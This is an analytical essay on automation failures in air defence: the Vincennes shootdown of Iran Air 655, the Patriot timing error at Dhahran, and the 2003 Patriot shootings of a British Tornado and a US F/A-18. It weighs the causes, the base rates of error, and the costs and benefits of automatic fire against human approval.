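The Navy ordered the Vincennes to the Gulf on 20 April 1988, and it sailed five days later. It left a fleet exercise early and missed two exercises that normally prepared ships for the region. The Navy's top officer, Admiral Carlisle Trost, had objected to sending it. The officer coordinating the ship's air defence on the morning of the shootdown had not finished qualifying for the position.

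Fogarty still found the ship's training adequate. In May the crew had practised in the Philippines with ordinary air traffic nearby, and had also trained against small-boat attacks. There was also a reason to hurry, since Iran was building launch sites for Silkworm anti-ship missiles near the Strait of Hormuz and Crowe considered Aegis the best defence against them. It is unclear whether the missed exercises would have helped. But if haste contributed at all, it did so by sending a crew into crowded airspace before they were fully prepared. The important design decisions had been made many years earlier.

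### USS Sides and the memory of the Stark

The frigate Sides, an older and simpler ship, was about 18 miles from the Vincennes. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, followed the same aircraft and heard the Vincennes describe it as an F-14. He had his crew point a missile-control radar at it, because a military pilot would probably have noticed and reacted. The aircraft kept climbing. Carlson's crew detected no signals from a fighter's radar, and he knew the F-14 posed little threat to ships. Two of his sailors recalled identifying the aircraft as a regular airline flight. Carlson decided it was no threat and turned his attention to another aircraft.

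Carlson had read his own instruments correctly, and the data in the Vincennes's computers matched his reading throughout. But he did not tell Rogers his judgement, because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own. This is an unusual kind of automation bias, because Carlson deferred to a more advanced system on another ship.

Carlson had an easier job because nobody was shooting at his ship and the aircraft was not flying towards it. He also took the absence of radar signals from the aircraft as a sign that it was harmless, while Rogers knew that an F-14 could approach with its radar off. Still, Carlson's example shows that an alert crew with less advanced equipment could reach the right answer in the time available.

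After the attack on the Stark, the Navy had made clear to captains that they did not have to wait to be fired on. Fogarty listed the attack among the reasons for Rogers's decision and thought the crew had it in mind.

Later events probably did more to make the crew expect an F-14. Iranian fighters took off from Bandar Abbas during a battle with American ships on 18 April. Iran had since moved F-14s there, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of those challenges, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A crew could easily conclude that an aircraft worth challenging was almost certainly military, although well over a thousand airline flights crossed the area each week.

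So the Stark may help explain why Rogers thought it his duty to fire at an attacker, but it does much less to explain why he thought this aircraft was attacking. The US Department of Defense's published list of the reasons he gave Fogarty does not mention the Stark, though censors blacked out one item.

The Navy had reprimanded the Stark's captain, but Fogarty recommended no discipline for anyone on the Vincennes. Crist sent the air-defence adviser a letter of censure, but the defense secretary, on Crowe's advice, ordered him to withdraw it. Rogers received a medal at the end of his tour. Any captain who compared the two cases could see that failing to shoot would hurt his career more than shooting at the wrong aircraft.

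### Costs and changes

The shooting killed 290 civilians and did very little measurable harm to American military strength. The United States lost no aircraft, ships or crew. The Navy kept using Aegis, and Crowe recommended keeping an Aegis cruiser in the region. Iran accepted a United Nations resolution for a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks later, after a series of defeats on land, so the shooting does not seem to have prolonged the war that had brought American ships to the Gulf. Of the three ways errors might reduce an advantage, only the political one has much support in this case.

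The government's first account made the political damage worse. Crowe told the public the aircraft had been diving at high speed outside its normal corridor while sending signals that marked it as an F-14. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared those statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted each of them. Crowe also said the Vincennes had been in international waters, and later admitted this was wrong. Some of these errors came from the ship's reports, but in Iran they must have looked like lies. According to Cox, Iranians still believe the attack was deliberate.

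Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens, and Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Fogarty also proposed that some of the approaching drones in live-fire exercises fly like airliners and send airline codes, close to simulated enemies, so that crews would have to practise holding their fire. In 1990 the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which studied displays and team training.

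## The Patriot shootings of 2003: how the system came to fire on allied aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three airmen aboard. Between the two shootings, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. The Patriot system had misidentified both of the lost aircraft, showing them on its screens as incoming missiles. These shootings are therefore much better evidence about unreliable automation than the Vincennes case, in which the ship's computers tracked the airliner correctly and the crew misread them.

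### An automatic mode built for nuclear war

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the Army psychologist John Hawley recalls asking an engineer at Patriot's main contractor where the rules for the system's automatic mode had come from. The engineer said they came from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once a person authorised it to start, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was a reasonable design for defending against the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly among the targets and a computer can easily mistake one object for another.

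Patriot also inherited a design that, in automatic mode, gave operators very few points at which they could influence the computer's choices without stopping it.

Hawley took part in studies of the system before the Army fielded it in January 1984. Some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal mode. The studies suggested it should not be, because its rules were too brittle to use against aircraft, and the Army first instructed crews to leave it off. The mode stayed in the system because it already existed and might be useful in a Cold War emergency.

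Iraq's Scud missile attacks in 1991 created an emergency for Patriot crews. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an interception, so the crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down. The Army was delighted with Patriot after the war, although investigators later disputed how many Scuds it had stopped. According to Hawley, pride turned into complacency, and crews came to rely on automatic mode even though the original guidance had told them not to use it.

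### A third of a second at Dhahran

The 1991 Gulf War had given the Army a good reason for caution. A tiny timing error led to the deaths of 28 soldiers at Dhahran, and GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) gives the figures needed to understand the error.

Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, as whole numbers. To predict where a missile would be, it had to convert that count into seconds, which means multiplying by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals, and the computer had only 24 bits to store it in. The stored value fell short by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the total error was:

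3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

When Patriot's radar detects something that looks like a Scud, its computer calculates a range gate, the small region of sky where the object should appear next, and ignores everything outside it. An error in the system's time puts the gate in the wrong place, as GAO's figures show.

| Hours since last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
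|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The last row implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the shift about 575 metres. At either speed, the shift is far more than the roughly 137 metres beyond which the system lost its target. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours and never fired at the Scud.

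The Army had most of what it needed to prevent this. On 11 February 1991 it received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The drift grows in proportion to time and Patriot fails when it reaches 50 per cent, so the limit was 20 hours. The Army released corrected software on 16 February but did not work out the limit. On 21 February it warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The Scud hit the barracks on 25 February. The new software reached Dhahran the next day, after delays in arranging transport.

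Faster delivery of the new software would have helped, but the Army could have saved those soldiers without it. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so the message of 21 February would have been enough if it had told crews to restart every few hours. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict, but it lacked a clear idea of how the system failed and how crews were using it. American commanders had declined to attach data recorders for fear of shutting the system down, so the evidence came from Israel.

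### The warning of 1992 and the tests that followed

In 1992 Hawley was working on automated command and control at Fort Bliss, the home of the Army's air-defence school. He read the research on how people supervise automated machines, and concluded that the Army would run into problems if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. Someone who only watches a machine tends to lose concentration during long quiet periods, and then has only seconds to work out what is happening when the machine goes wrong. Hawley urged caution on the people who developed the system and its training, and wrote a paper making the case. He failed to persuade them, and moved on to other projects at the end of the year.

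Twelve years later, a senior warrant officer from the team investigating the shootings told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". This story comes from Hawley himself and favors him, and the 1992 version was never published. He says specialists can predict the kinds of error that a design will produce, but not when or how often they will happen. His warning therefore gave the Army a reason to change how it trained crews and used the mode, but no estimate of how many aircraft would be lost.

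The Army's own trials provided more direct evidence. According to CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*, a 1996 Pentagon report described very high levels of fratricide in tests in the early 1990s, and the military confirmed friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one case, a crew using simulated missiles would have shot down four F-16s flying in formation if the missiles had been real. For *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Boese obtained a similar admission from the military's Joint Forces Command about exercises in March 2000 and April 2002.

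Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, reports that a series of operational tests showed Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Engineers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and crews did not learn of it through training or procedures. Testers assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes but never checked whether they could. When operators did badly in a test, officials usually called it a training problem to deal with later, but they mostly did not follow up.

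### Crowded skies and false missiles

The Army sent Patriot to the 2003 war to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, notes that the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon head of operational testing, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when nearly everything in the sky was American or British.

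The crews thought they were shooting at missiles. FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* cites a battery commander who said that even an unknown aircraft with dead IFF was off limits if it was flying in an approved corridor. That rule applied only to what the computer classified as an aircraft, so it did not protect an aircraft the computer had classified as a missile.

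Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with Patriot units, found that false missiles appeared on radar screens hundreds of times before and during the invasion (*"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms*, 2004). Some of the tracks matched nothing in the sky, and others were friendly aircraft. Crews tried to check them with other batteries over cell phones that often did not work. Usually the computer corrected itself. Riggs told CBS News that in one command post, a technician from the manufacturer ran in shouting at the crew not to shoot.

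Pilots knew about the danger too. UPI (2003) reported that the Navy pilot Nathan White, in his last e-mail home, listed avoiding Patriot missiles among his main concerns.

### The Tornado, 22 March

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile destroyed it at 23:48 Greenwich time on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so accounts give both dates. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

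Ground crew checked the aircraft's encrypted IFF before take-off and found it working, and the navigator checked the switches during the flight. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had responded to any IFF interrogation during the mission. The most likely cause was a failed power supply, which did not always trigger a cockpit warning in the Tornado. There was a procedure for aircraft that had lost their IFF, but this crew had no reason to use it.

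At just under 18,000 feet the pilot began to descend towards the base. His flight path now matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the battery got no reply to its IFF query. The crew, who had been watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

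The inquiry criticised the classification rules for being far too broad. Programmers had written them to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, rather than tailoring them to those Iraq was known to have. In The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), Theodore Postol, a weapons analyst at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that the only such missile in the region was the American HARM, which flies at about twice the speed of sound, while the Tornado must have been flying well below it. He asked how the software could confuse them. The published British findings describe the criteria as broad but don't otherwise explain the confusion.

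Postol also doubted that the Tornado's IFF had failed. He inferred that the battery's data recorder was off, so nobody could confirm that the battery had sent its IFF query properly. His point about the battery is fair, but no reply was recorded earlier in the flight, which makes a fault on the aircraft more likely.

The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of air traffic, which the inquiry thought would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. They also had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry also counted this as a cause, but the lack of a direct link to headquarters seems to have mattered more, because if the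 Tornado's IFF had lost power, its Mode 1 would probably have failed too. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, also points out that the crew had no backup way to identify the aircraft when IFF failed.

Sources disagree about how much time the crew had. The British inquiry put it at about one minute, and thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. Hawley's 2007 review gives less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure seems more reliable, because the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley mentions his in passing in a discussion of ballistic missiles. The difference affects how much blame falls on the crew's training, because different training could have saved the aircraft if the crew had a minute, but almost any crew with only ten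 seconds would have followed the screen.

It is also unclear how far the computer fired by itself. The Ministry of Defence describes a crew deciding to launch, while Hawley traces both shootings to the use of automatic mode.

The two governments stressed different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), from the American Forces Press Service, reports that the American military command blamed the Tornado's IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause and named Patriot's classification criteria and rules of engagement as well as the IFF. The British account is more convincing because aircraft equipment fails regularly in any war, and a defence system that treats a descending aircraft as a missile when it gets no IFF reply will eventually fire on a friendly one.

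### The F-16, 24 March

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot believed an enemy missile system was targeting him and fired a HARM, which damaged the radar, as Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported from a military briefing. Nobody was hurt, apparently because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery, according to an official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003). Riggs, who was there, said the soldiers mistook the explosion for Iraqi mortar fire.

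CBS News dates this to 25 March, but the briefing put it on Monday, which was the 24th. CBS also says it happened nine days before the F/A-18 was lost, which points to the 24th.

If Postol was right about the HARM, Patriot's rules guarded against a weapon that only friendly aircraft carried in this war, and one of those aircraft had now fired it at a Patriot. Few details are public about why the radar locked on, so the incident is weak evidence about the software, but it does show that both pilots and Patriot crews had trouble telling who was friendly. Other pilots whom Patriot radars had locked on to dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and radioed control aircraft for help, according to a historian quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*.

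### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado shooting, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They told batteries to put their launchers on standby, Hawley writes in *Patriot Wars*. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley's earlier article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) says the practice began after the friendly-fire incidents, without specifying which one. His description of the F/A-18's loss depends on the later, more specific account.

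On the night of 2 April, White and another pilot were near Karbala, flying their F/A-18s back to their carrier. In an early report, *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*, CBS News said White was on a bombing run, but the military investigation found that he was returning. Aviation Safety Network's user-editable entry, *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, gives the time as 00:45 local on 3 April, which may explain why sources differ on the date.

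A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to its battalion's command centre, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery's position and the troops under its protection. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the track was a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which cites the military's summary.

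The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order to bring launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure. Two missiles were launched, and one or both destroyed the aircraft.

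The Washington Post reported that the centre had ordered the launch of two missiles, which makes the launch sound deliberate. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of a news story, instead quotes the military's summary as stating that the centre ordered the battery to "launch status" and that someone broke the procedures for doing so. If the quotation is accurate, it fits Hawley's account better than the Post's report does.

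Accounts also differ on what the radars detected. In the military's summary, the crews mistook the F/A-18 itself for a missile. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, and that there was no object where the computer placed it. The interceptor then searched the area with its own radar seeker and found White's aircraft. In MIT Technology Review, Postol proposed that neighbouring batteries picked up one another's signals and that the computers joined the resulting false targets to real aircraft.

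If interference was the cause, the second battery's report was much weaker evidence than the crews believed, because two batteries of the same type, with similar software and in the same electronic clutter, could easily make the same mistake.

An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In December 2004, the military command announced that it would discipline nobody. By then the Air Force had long since stopped batteries from firing without its permission.

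The standby order complicates the case for having forces learn quickly in the field. Commanders reacted to the Tornado's loss within days, the kind of speed Hegseth asks for, but they didn't check how their improvised safeguard would interact with automatic mode. As a result, an order to get ready caused the system to fire. The Army later replaced the safeguard with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires a person to approve each engagement explicitly. That fix could also have been quick if someone had thought of it, so the lesson is more about testing changes than making them slowly.

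### What the investigators found

The British inquiry, the Defense Science Board and Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory used different evidence and reported to different authorities. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) called the shootings unfortunate and focused on the nine Iraqi missiles Patriot had intercepted. The investigators also credited those interceptions but were much more critical of how the Army had used the system.

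The British inquiry and the Defense Science Board both counted IFF failures among the causes. The board judged that the encrypted mode had performed very poorly, and said this had already been clear in many training exercises. It was "puzzled" that nobody had found the will to fix it. The British inquiry added that the people who wrote aircraft return routes had not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

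Communications were weak well beyond the one battery in Kuwait. The board found that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft lacked the links to share data and the software to match one radar's tracks with another's, and that a battery could be "very much alone". Military planners tended to assume that the three systems did share their data.

The board also thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to the war in Iraq. It made sense against a mass missile attack, when people could not keep up. But in Iraq there were nine missile engagements among some 41,000 coalition flights, or about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so operators could have had more control.

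Finally, the British inquiry found that training had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. Hawley also describes a culture of trusting the system "without question". The Army's own board criticised "rote drills", in which crews became good at routines without learning to judge unusual situations. The Army had also shortened training after 1991 and put inexperienced people in key positions.

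Hawley reviewed 20 years of human-factors reports on Patriot and found that his own colleagues had concentrated on details such as displays and symbols. They had missed the bigger change, which was that operators had gradually gone from running the system to merely supervising it.

### What was premature

Patriot had been in service for 19 years when it shot down the Tornado, so the Army had not rushed the system as a whole. The automation failed in both shootings by reporting a missile where there was none. People also failed, but mostly by doing what the Army had taught them to do. In the Stark and Vincennes cases, by contrast, a crew that used its equipment properly would probably have done much better.

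The Army also knew enough to act. Patriot had engaged friendly aircraft in tests, exercises had shown that IFF was unreliable, and Hawley had explained why crews would struggle to catch the computer's mistakes. Some details were new in 2003, particularly the danger created by the standby order, and no test is likely to have reproduced the exact radar interference near Karbala. But even without those details, a commander could know that the computer could mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy and that the crew might believe it.

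Tests of Patriot found the problem, and the Army fielded the system anyway. Kane and Chaudhry less accurately present it as a system that failed in spite of decades of testing. More testing would have achieved little unless someone had the power to act on the results. Hawley saw the same thing after the war, when crews in a 2006 trial of new Patriot software again shot down simulated friendly aircraft. Officials pressed his team to pass the software with a promise of later fixes. Army rules required a plan to fix faulty equipment, but not one to fix faulty training.

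One of two premature uses of Patriot was relying on automatic mode in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Engineers added automation gradually as threats became faster, and the crews' job changed a little each time, so the Army never made a single decision to field a nearly autonomous weapon and never had to show that it was ready. Haste explains little of this, since the Army had 12 years between the 1991 and 2003 wars to fix the problem.

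The other decision was to let the battery in Kuwait fire in self-defence before its communications equipment had arrived. Haste probably did contribute here, although the reason for it was an ongoing war in which Iraqi missiles were a real threat to Kuwait. Commanders could have kept the battery on and let it fire at ballistic missiles, but withheld permission to fire at supposed anti-radiation missiles until the crew could talk to headquarters. The crew would have faced some risk from anti-radiation missiles, which Iraq may not have had, but the Tornado would very probably have landed safely.

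## What the Patriot shootings cost, and why rare errors mattered so much

Patriot did the job the Army sent it to Iraq to do. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas defended by Patriot batteries, and crews fired at all nine. The Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, and found that none of the missiles caused deaths or damage among coalition troops. But Patriot also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen, and an F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar.

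The perfect score covers only the missiles that crews fired at. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the Army's air-defence command counted at least 23 Iraqi ballistic and cruise missiles, and Patriots did not engage 14 of them. Four were out of range and one blew up soon after launch. The command did not explain why Patriots did not engage the other nine, though it implied that at least three were heading where they would do no harm. A military spokesperson had earlier said that crews let six missiles go for that reason.

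Patriot mistook aircraft for missiles, and in the same war its crews shot down no cruise missiles, which fly low and are easy to confuse with aircraft. According to Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind patriot missile system as critics question its value*, one hit the harbour in Kuwait City on 29 March and injured two people. An analyst quoted in the article said that Patriot never detected it.

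It is hard to say how many lives the nine interceptions saved. Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation think tank, told SpaceNews that Patriot had probably saved hundreds. The Scud that hit the barracks at Dhahran in 1991 killed 28 soldiers. Nine hits like that would have killed about 250, but most missiles that get through don't land on a full barracks. Even one such hit, though, would have killed about nine times as many people as the two shootings did. Judged by losses alone, Patriot was well worth having in Iraq, but that doesn't show whether the Army could have had the nine interceptions without the two shootings.

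### Eighteen per cent or 25 per cent

Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war. Nine were against missiles and two, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board lists the F-16 incident as a third case of fratricide, and including it raises the error rate to 3 of 12, or 25 per cent.

The lower figure is the better measure of how often Patriot fired at the wrong thing, because in the third incident only the F-16 pilot fired. Patriot still partly caused that incident, if Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) is right that the crew had left the battery running automatically while they took cover and it misidentified the F-16 as an enemy.

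Even the 18 per cent combines two very different records. The computer had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so nine of the ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles were correct. It had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and none of the nine correct engagements was against a missile of that kind. The rule that let crews defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles therefore led to only one engagement in the war, which killed two allied airmen.

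### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

A system that is wrong in 18 per cent of its engagements sounds hopelessly unreliable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by single aircraft), and Patriot shot down two of them:

2 ÷ 41,000 = 1 in 20,500

The two figures describe the same events. They differ so much because there were about 4,600 friendly sorties for each missile that Patriot engaged. The base rate is the frequency of whatever a detector is meant to find. When it is very low, even a detector that seldom makes a mistake will have a large share of false alarms, because it has far more chances to raise a false alarm than a correct one.

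The share of engagements that are wrong depends on three numbers. If F is the number of friendly sorties, p the chance that Patriot wrongly engages any one of them, and M the number of real missiles it engages, then:

wrongful share = (F × p) ÷ (F × p + M)

For 2003, F × p is 41,000 × 1/20,500, or 2, and M is 9, so the share is 2 ÷ 11, or 18 per cent. For the share to fall to 1 per cent with the same nine missiles, Patriot's error rate would have had to be about one in 450,000 sorties, roughly 22 times lower than it was.

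The number of sorties is a crude measure of how often Patriot could make a mistake, because one aircraft could pass several batteries. The Defense Science Board estimated that about 60 Patriot units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. Each extra battery added chances for a mistake, while the number of Iraqi missiles stayed the same. John Pike, a defence analyst quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), said the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together.

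The rate of 1 in 20,500 is imprecise because it rests on only two events. The true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 170,000. The 41,000 sorties also include many flown after the second shooting, when batteries could no longer fire freely. If about half the sorties came before that, the rate while batteries could fire freely was closer to 1 in 10,000. The figure also describes the machine and its crews together. The hundreds of false missiles that the reporter Robert Riggs described show that the computer alone was wrong far more often.

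Ordinary testing could not have confirmed such a low error rate in advance. By a common rule of thumb, if a system makes no mistakes in testing, its true error rate is probably below three divided by the number of trials. To show that Patriot shot at fewer than 1 in 20,500 friendly aircraft, testers would have needed about 61,500 flights without a mistake, 1.5 times as many as the coalition flew in the war. But Patriot had already engaged friendly aircraft in several exercises, each presumably with far fewer flights than the war. The Army should have concluded from those failures that the error rate was too high for a sky as crowded as Iraq's.

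### The same setting in a different war

Suppose the same system, with the same crews and error rate, had fought an enemy who fired 900 ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft flew only 4,100 sorties.

| | Iraq, 2003 | Imagined missile war |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly sorties | 41,000 | 4,100 |
| Enemy missiles engaged | 9 | 900 |
| Wrongful engagements per sortie | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Expected wrongful engagements | 2 | 0.2 |
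| Share of engagements that are wrong | 18% | 0.02% |

An expected 0.2 wrongful engagements per war means that Patriot would shoot down one friendly aircraft in every five such wars, on average. The system is the same in both columns, but a commander in the second war would call it extremely reliable.

The error rate would probably rise. Crews under heavy attack would be quicker to believe a missile warning, and interceptors and debris would clutter the radar. But even if Patriot made mistakes ten times as often, it would wrongly engage two aircraft while engaging 900 missiles.

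The choice between automatic fire and human approval depends on the same numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that requiring crews to approve each shot prevents every wrongful engagement but lets one missile in ten through. In the imagined war, requiring approval would save 0.2 aircraft but let 90 missiles through, so almost any commander would choose automatic fire. In Iraq, it would have saved two aircraft and let about one missile through. That choice is much harder, and the better option depends on where the missile lands.

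In practice, approval would probably have done less harm than that in Iraq and more in the imagined war. A crew can give each missile its full attention when nine arrive in a month, but not when dozens arrive at once. Although Hawley criticises the Army, he favours a high level of automation against large salvos, which could overwhelm people. He warns that operators who trust the machine too little in such an attack can do harm by holding it back.

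Patriot engaged no real anti-radiation missiles in Iraq, so a rule against firing at targets classified as such missiles would have saved the Tornado without preventing any real interceptions. Commanders could not be sure of that beforehand, but Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, told the Los Angeles Times that if crews could not tell a missile from an aircraft, they needed much more restrictive rules about when to fire.

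### Losing permission to fire

For the argument about military advantage, the most important consequence came after the second shooting, which destroyed an F/A-18. Army Patriot units operated under Air Force control, and Hawley writes that the Air Force then took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its controllers approved the particular shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for controllers to do that. In effect, he concludes, the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". No battery fired again during the invasion, and luckily no more missiles came.

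This is the best evidence in the Patriot case that errors can make a force lose the use of a weapon, but most of it comes from Hawley, who cites no written order. Trench Art describes a milder restriction, under which commanders barred crews from putting launchers on fully automatic. However, Hawley led the Army's study of the human side of the shootings, and one of the first improvements the U.S. Army listed gives his account some indirect support. It was a satellite radio link from battalions to the higher headquarters that identified targets and authorised engagements. Such a link matters much more if a battalion has to ask before it fires.

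Two mistakes in tens of thousands of flights led commanders to give up a working missile defence, partly because they could not easily keep the useful part of Patriot and switch off the dangerous part. After the Tornado's loss, they could still have banned shots at supposed anti-radiation missiles and left ballistic missile defence alone. But the computer then labelled the F/A-18 a ballistic missile, so an order to fire only at ballistic missiles would no longer have reliably protected aircraft. The safe course was to have someone outside the battery check every shot.

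The Air Force's decision may well have been right. Iraq's missile fire was already falling off when the F/A-18 was lost on 2 April. Boese notes that coalition spokesmen had announced six of the nine interceptions by 24 March. With fewer missiles and thousands of friendly flights still to come, the next object that Patriot classified as a missile was more likely to be a friendly aircraft than it had been in the first week. The Air Force accepted some risk, since coalition commanders were worried about chemical warheads and crews had only about 90 seconds to detect and engage one type of Iraqi rocket, the FROG-7. But Iraq never exploited the reduced protection, so the reduction did no measurable harm.

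Pilots had lost confidence before the Air Force acted. Trench Art quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth as writing that many allied pilots thought Patriot a greater threat than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile. One F-16 pilot said of the radar a fellow airman had hit, "That's one radar they can't target us with any more." Fear like this can make a force less effective even when nobody shoots, because a pilot who is dodging a friendly radar has less attention for the mission. Nobody seems to have counted the missions it disrupted, and the 41,000 sorties flown in 30 days do not suggest that it slowed the air campaign much.

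Kane and Chaudhry warn that soldiers will bypass AI whose failures nobody has mapped, and they expect a system's own operators to be the ones who lose faith in it. In Iraq, Patriot's operators mostly kept trusting it, while the pilots it might kill and the commanders responsible for them stopped. This makes an unreliable weapon even harder to field, because even if its crews trust it, the people its mistakes endanger, or their commanders, may have the power to take it out of use.

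The shootings did little political damage. Britain lost two airmen to an ally's weapon and publicly criticised its design, but responded mainly with technical changes of its own. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Royal Air Force would fit all its Tornados of that type with new IFF equipment by mid-2007. A senior officer complained that Patriot's targeting rules were so generic that many coalition aircraft could meet them.

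### Repairs after 2003

By July 2003 the Army's lessons-learned centre had produced a frank briefing on the shootings. According to Government Executive, it advised running the system manually, avoiding leaving batteries to fight on their own, and relying more on agreed safe zones for aircraft. In earlier exercises, queries from too many systems at once had overloaded some aircraft transponders, which suggests that crowding more batteries into an area could make each one's IFF worse. Crews had also lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles.

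Besides the radio links, the Army revised the software that identifies objects and matches tracks from different sensors, and later added the Weapon Safe setting. It also tried moving the decision to fire from two people in a battery's van to a larger team at battalion headquarters, which could see more of the air picture. Trainers began using situations like those of 2003 and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted the system could be wrong.

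The repairs gave operators more ways to intervene, and therefore more to understand. Army evaluators concluded that the new software tested in 2006 required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for, Hawley reported in 2007. The Army bought extra training equipment, but Hawley later wrote in Armed Forces Journal that the Army had done little to adopt the teaching method his team thought mattered most, repeated practice on hard cases under expert instructors. It also kept moving operators to other jobs before they became highly skilled at this one.

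The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, found in ground tests of the next software version that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, engaged some it should have left alone and failed to engage others it should have shot at. Its *Patriot/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* records these results for 2009. The Army could not test a new encrypted form of IFF, called Mode 5, because civil aviation authorities feared that its signals might affect air safety. In its 2013 review, DOT&E judged, for the third operational test in a row, that training was inadequate for complex engagements. The Army had transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators before the test began.

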